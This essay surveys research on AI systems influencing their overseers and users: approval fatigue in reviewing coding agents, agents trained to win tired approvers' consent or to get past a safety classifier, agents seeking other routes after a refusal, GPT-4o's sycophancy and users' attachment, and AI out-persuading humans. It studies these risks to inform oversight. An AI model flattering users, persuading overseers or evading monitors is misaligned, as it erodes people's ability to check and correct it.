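Experiments with paid evaluators can show whether people recognise a wrong answer when the right one is known, but they reveal much less about how an assistant might treat an individual user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. The correct answer also stayed the same throughout Wen's experiment, so the experiment measured mistaken approval rather than a change in what people want.

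*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to real use. Its participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model, and some of their decisions had real stakes. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative methods and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Such studies can provide realistic response rates for simulated users, but they don't show what happens when a model is then trained on ratings from the people it influenced.

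### What a rating can tell the developer

The DR-MDP assumes that a person has a definite reward function at any moment. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. People compared pieces of text and failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter secretly swapped their choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in a set of human ratings, identical content received scores across the entire scale. If a person had no clear preference to begin with, a different rating next month doesn't show that the assistant has changed her. Developers would first have to ask her the same question twice, without any influence in between, to see how much her answers vary on their own.

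Standard checks may also miss a corrupted reward signal. In Wu's experiments with reward models, the signal lost half its strength when between a sixth and a third of the preference labels were wrong, but the usual accuracy measure hardly changed.

One proposed remedy is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) collects them after evaluators have seen a simulation of what happens when they follow the assistant's advice. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, assistants trained this way were significantly more useful than those trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. This should help when people give a good rating only because they don't yet know the outcome, for example when the assistant falsely claims to have booked a ticket.

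Having people rate in hindsight doesn't help when the outcome includes a change in the person. The news reader who now craves alarming stories would look back on the first alarming story and give it 4 points. Collecting ratings later moves the standard closer to her final preferences, and that standard permits the most influence.

To detect such a change, a developer could keep a randomly chosen group of people away from the assistant for several months, then ask them and the assistant's users the same questions. The comparison would provide an estimate of how preferences develop without the assistant, which is required to apply three of Carroll and colleagues' notions. If the two groups answered differently, the comparison would not show whether users had learned something or been manipulated. Krueger and colleagues warn against training a system to keep preferences as they are, because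 people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

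## Tired approvers and attached users of deployed systems

The raters in the training experiments judged answers for a few minutes at a time, but developers supervise coding agents every working day, and some people talk to the same chatbot for more than a year. Companies and researchers have begun to record how these overseers change.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Their position paper reports no new measurements, so its argument depends on other people's studies.

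One study it cites measured a loss of skill in doctors. At four Polish centres, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using an AI detection aid. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

### Approving an agent's actions

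A coding agent writes software and runs commands, some of which can delete files or leak passwords. By default, many agents ask the user for permission before running a command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. That alone is weak evidence that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts.

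Anthropic also reports a more informative test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

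Auto mode, in which a separate classifier judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 that the classifier let through, people blocked 6. If they had blocked these at the same rate as the rest, they would have blocked about 16, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Adding human review after the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

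The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who saw the command after many prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

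Many users also set the agent to ask for approval less often. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

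Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve too much when they get few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately approved 40% of these excessive actions (96 of 238). Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They got about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Most of their rules were "ask", and they then approved what the agent asked for. Some may have liked the extra actions, since the study counted anything outside the original request as excessive.

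People who are careful about one kind of check may not be careful about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than other developers, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make people check closely. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

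### Reviewers over seven months

These studies mostly compare people at one moment, but *Habituation at the Gate*, by Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), follows the same 400 reviewers over time. Each reviewer judged at least ten code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last.

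In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think that habituation fits the data best, because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers comment mostly on faults. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

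Interviews and usage data are also mixed on whether people oversee agents less carefully as they gain experience. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes under pressure to deliver. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. However, Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some overseers may therefore be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance, which could be just as effective for actions they can undo.

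Planted errors could distinguish between these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known mistakes into an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer finds them, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake threats. If a reviewer misses a type of fault that she caught in January, she has become less careful, even if the agent's code has improved. Regular tests of this kind would give developers direct evidence of whether an agent's overseers are vigilant, at least for the kinds of mistakes planted.

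### From weak checks to worse training

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise without the developer intending it. A tired overseer approves a doubtful plan that an alert one would question, because the summary reads well. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to produce whatever gets a tired person to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careful checking even less likely, which makes the next round of training data worse.

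| Link in the loop | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts make people check less | Refusals of planted commands fell from about 17% to 5% within a session | Measured, but the cause is uncertain |
| Weaker checks let more bad actions through | Testers approved 86% of planted commands | Measured in a test environment |
| Developers train on users' approval | OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train GPT-4o | Documented for a chatbot |
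| This training favours outputs that win approval without being better | Experiments with simulated users | Shown in simulations, conjectured for approvals of agents' actions |
| Such outputs make people check even less | No direct measurement in these studies | Conjectured |

None of these studies follows one system through the whole loop. Even if every link is real, the effect could level off, as a lender's retraining settles when borrowers react only weakly. To find out whether it does, a developer would have to measure how much each round of training reduces checking and how much that reduction distorts the next round.

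Anthropic responded to tired approvers by asking them for fewer approvals and having a classifier decide which actions to allow. This was a clear improvement in its test, and the classifier's block rate, unlike the testers', did not change with session length. But the classifier missed 12% of the synthetic examples that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If a developer trained an agent on which actions the classifier allows, the agent could learn to get past it, and the loop would start again with the classifier in the human's place.

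Claude Code still falls back on asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and by then the user may be out of practice at reviewing requests. Even if the user refuses, *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to reach the goal, which defeats the purpose of refusing if the user objected to the goal and not just to the command.

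### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest documented case of training on approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

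A week after the release, OpenAI explained the sycophancy in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI didn't report a test with only the new reward removed, so we don't know how much that reward contributed.

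Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

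In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it would do less to prevent dependence, since users who depend on a chatbot may stay satisfied for as long as they have it.

### Removal, return and retirement

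When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the model, and others felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within about a day to bring it back, and paying subscribers had it again within a week. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

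OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI retired the model.

One reading of these events is that the model's effect on its users made OpenAI less willing to withdraw it. Part of this is well supported, since OpenAI had already removed the model and changed its decision after users protested. The model needn't have intended this, because training on ratings favours a manner that people like, and people who like it object when the model is removed.

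It is much less clear that GPT-4o had changed these people. People also protest the loss of products that can't persuade them. Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985 and brought the old one back within three months because customers protested. Users with established routines had a practical reason to object to GPT-4o's removal, especially without notice. Some may have preferred a warm style all along, in which case the model attracted them without making them more dependent.

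Comparing the two withdrawals doesn't settle the question. The April version had been out for only a few days, and a familiar version of the same model replaced it. By August, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months, long enough for people to become attached to it but also to build routines around it.

GPT-4o's retirement in 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this reading, that attachment makes a model practically impossible to withdraw. The protests seem to have delayed the removal by about six months, but the remaining users had too little influence to stop it. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have kept using the model, because after August 2025 ChatGPT offered it only to paying subscribers, and not as the default.

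An experiment could test the explanation. A developer would randomly give new users either a warm or a plain version of an equally capable model, withdraw it after several months, and compare how strongly the two groups wanted it back. If the warm group wanted it back much more, that would show that the model's manner had made it harder to withdraw. The developer would also learn how much withdrawal hurts users, which it needs to know before claiming that shutting the model down does no harm on average.

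### How far one conversation can move people

Any bound on how strongly people respond to an agent has to allow for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Conversations with a persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes.

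| Persuader | Shift in attitude compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

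Much of the AI's advantage came from how quickly it could write. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each one, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. A developer could limit messages to an overseer in the same way, although an effect of nearly 10 points would remain.

A rule against false statements might not help much. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in attitude well, and accurate claims were associated with the shift about as strongly as inaccurate ones. An agent could therefore still be very persuasive by making many claims that are all true.

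Suppose a supervisor approves any proposal she rates above 50 on a similar scale. If every conversation with the agent raised her rating by 13 points, the agent would win approval for all the proposals she would otherwise have rated between 37 and 50. Individual shifts vary widely. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Some of them might have changed their answers anyway.

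Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters little for an overseer who decides right after reading the agent's message. For an overseer who talks to the agent every day, it matters more whether the effects build up, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

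These numbers don't give a response bound for an overseer. People may be harder to talk out of a decision about their own servers than out of a view on a policy they rarely think about. But the figures are averages for a few models following one persuasion strategy, while a bound has to cover the most effective messages an agent could find. An allowance of only one or two points per conversation would need strong evidence that the overseer is much harder to persuade than the people in these experiments.
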